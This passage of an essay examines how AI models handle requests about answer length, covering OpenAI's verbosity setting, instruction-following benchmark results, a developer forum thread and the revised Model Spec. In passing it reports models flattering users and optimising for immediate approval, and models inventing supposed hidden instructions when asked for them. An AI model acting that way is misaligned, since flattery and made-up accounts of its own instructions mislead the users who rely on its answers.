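The developers' guide concludes that the parameter scales length reliably "while preserving correctness and reasoning quality". Its evidence is too thin for that conclusion, since it shows one answer at each level for only two prompts and doesn't check whether the programs work. In OpenAI's later health tests, longer answers tended to score higher, which suggests that brevity lowers quality somewhat.

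### How well models follow requests about length

OpenAI's launch results for GPT-5 include three tests of how well models follow instructions. OpenAI ran the reasoning models, GPT-5 and o3, at high reasoning effort. GPT-4.1 answers without hidden reasoning.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLIE | Write text that meets set constraints | 99.0% | 98.4% | 65.8% |
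| MultiChallenge | Use information from earlier in a conversation | 69.6% | 60.4% | 46.2% |
| OpenAI's internal test | Follow difficult instructions based on developers' feedback | 64.0% | 47.4% | 49.1% |

None of these scores measures length control alone. COLLIE comes closest to testing a request for exactly 50 words, because its constraints are precise and some involve counting. The reasoning models met nearly all of COLLIE's constraints, while GPT-4.1 failed about a third. Presumably drafting and counting before answering helps, in which case people who ask for an exact length will do better with a model that reasons first.

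"Keep it short" sets no exact target, and a user may say it once and expect the assistant to follow it for the rest of the conversation. That makes it more like the tasks in the other two tests, where GPT-5 failed 30 to 36 percent of the time. Those tests cover many kinds of instruction, so GPT-5 might do better or worse on length.

Zhang, Das and Zhang tested this vaguer request more directly in 2024, though with older models. GPT-4o still gave wordy answers 29 percent of the time when told to be as concise as possible. Models may keep some caveats by design despite such requests, as with OpenAI's rule on regulated advice.

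The verbosity parameter may also fail sometimes. In *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that when reasoning is off, GPT-5.1 set to low verbosity behaves as if it were set to medium. Someone else replied that the setting works consistently at every level of reasoning effort.

The reply also includes hidden text that OpenAI supposedly adds to the prompt. This text rates verbosity on a scale from 1 to 10, where low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 5. The account comes from one forum user and is unconfirmed, and models can invent hidden instructions when asked for them.

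If the numbers are right, low and medium are only one step apart, and a developer could easily miss a small difference. The answers about the sky fit this, since nearly all the extra length came between medium and high. The poem fits less well because it more than doubled in length between low and medium. According to the same reply, another hidden instruction tells the model to be concise at every setting, which would make the levels harder to tell apart.

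The developer who started the thread could test whether the setting changes answer length by sending a hundred prompts at each level and comparing the average lengths. A handful of answers isn't enough, because a model's answers vary in length even when the prompt is the same. The reply suggests giving the model a more direct instruction, such as to answer in one sentence of at most 15 words.

### What people's settings reveal

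OpenAI's descriptions of these controls contain no figures on how many people change them. Even with such figures, it would be hard to work out what everyone else wants. Suppose a share u of users change the setting, and a fraction s of those choose shorter answers. If the people who changed it chose what they wanted, the share of all users who want shorter answers is at least

u × s

and at most

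u × s + (1 − u)

because the people who left the setting alone might all want shorter answers, or none of them might. With invented values of 5 percent for u and 80 percent for s, the true share could be anywhere from 4 to 99 percent. Some of the people who never touch the setting are happy with the default. Others don't know the setting exists, or are mildly annoyed but not enough to look for it.

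When users change a concision setting, their choice is in one respect better evidence of what they want than a preference label. They are choosing for their own questions, usually after using the default, and the choice affects every later answer they get. Someone who keeps a concise style for months is probably not reacting to a single bad answer. They may have forgotten the setting is on, though, so a developer would want to know whether they ever go back to the menu.

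The settings people choose can also show whether preferences differ by person or by task. No single default will suit everyone if some people choose short answers and others choose long ones for the same kind of work. But if one person uses low verbosity for shell commands and high verbosity for lesson plans, the difference comes from the task. OpenAI's developer guide recommends high verbosity for teaching, audits and handing work over to someone else, which suggests that the right length depends on the task.

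A developer's choice of verbosity is harder to interpret because developers pay by the token. At GPT-5's launch price of $10 per million output tokens, a million 560-token answers would cost $5,600, and a million 1,288-token answers would cost $12,880. A developer might choose low verbosity to save the difference even if the app's users would like more detail.

A developer would learn more by randomly giving half of new users a short default and half a long one, then counting how many in each group switch. If 6 percent switched from the long default and 2 percent from the short one, that would mean three times as many people disliked long answers enough to change the setting as disliked short ones. Most people in both groups would still have expressed no opinion.

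People who never open the menu get whatever the developer chose. The October 2026 update made GPT-6 Luna more concise and less flattering but did not change paying subscribers' main model. Tom's Guide suggests that anyone annoyed by ChatGPT's enthusiasm say so in their custom instructions. That may work for subscribers who follow the advice, but it doesn't help equally annoyed subscribers who don't know that custom instructions exist.

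### Preferences that the model infers

OpenAI now wants its models to work out more of these preferences for themselves. On 29 October 2026, the day it updated Luna, it published a new version of its Model Spec, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version drops most of the detailed guidance on style, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports, and has models adapt their style to what people prefer. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI reasons that preferences vary with language, culture and the individual, and that the evidence of what users prefer is what they say, along with the context.

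OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the Spec, described most of the document as guidelines that users and developers could change. The revision therefore matters most for people who haven't asked for anything. The old Spec had detailed directions for responding to them, and the new one relies more on the model to infer what they want.

A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec explains how the model should use context. In an example described by Infobae, a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. This is harder to apply to length, because an assistant that opened every answer by explaining that it had kept things short would be padding. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should use such information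 silently or naturally where possible, and should not overgeneralise from it. But users can't easily correct an assumption they don't know about. For example, someone who once asked for a shorter recipe might get thin answers about their tax return and never find out why.

The Spec treats objectivity more strictly than style. A user can explicitly ask for a one-sided answer, but the model shouldn't give one merely because it thinks the user would like it. A preference for brevity can conflict with this rule. In one of the Spec's examples, which thezvi quotes, a self-described committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the good answer includes what both supporters and critics say. Cutting the critics' views would make the answer shorter but slanted. A model that had learned this user likes short answers would need to shorten both sides.

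Style and content are hard to separate in other ways too. Thezvi objects that OpenAI removed guidance such as "be curious" and "love humanity" under the heading of style, because he sees these as more than stylistic preferences. Similarly, a warning about rip currents makes an answer about cycling to the beach longer, but whether to include it is mainly a question about safety.

Another passage that thezvi quotes is critical of models that optimise "for immediate approval". Under the Spec, the model should consider how the user might respond if they had relevant information or thought about it more, without treating its prediction as the user's decision. This comes close to distinguishing quick ratings from what people want over time. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the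 Spec. It is exploring new training methods to teach them the Spec's values, but has not yet published results.

Like settings, inferring preferences from context works best for users who speak up, but Kim and colleagues found that disappointed users often don't. A user who silently skims a long answer leaves much the same record as one who enjoyed it, so the model gets little evidence that it should write less next time.
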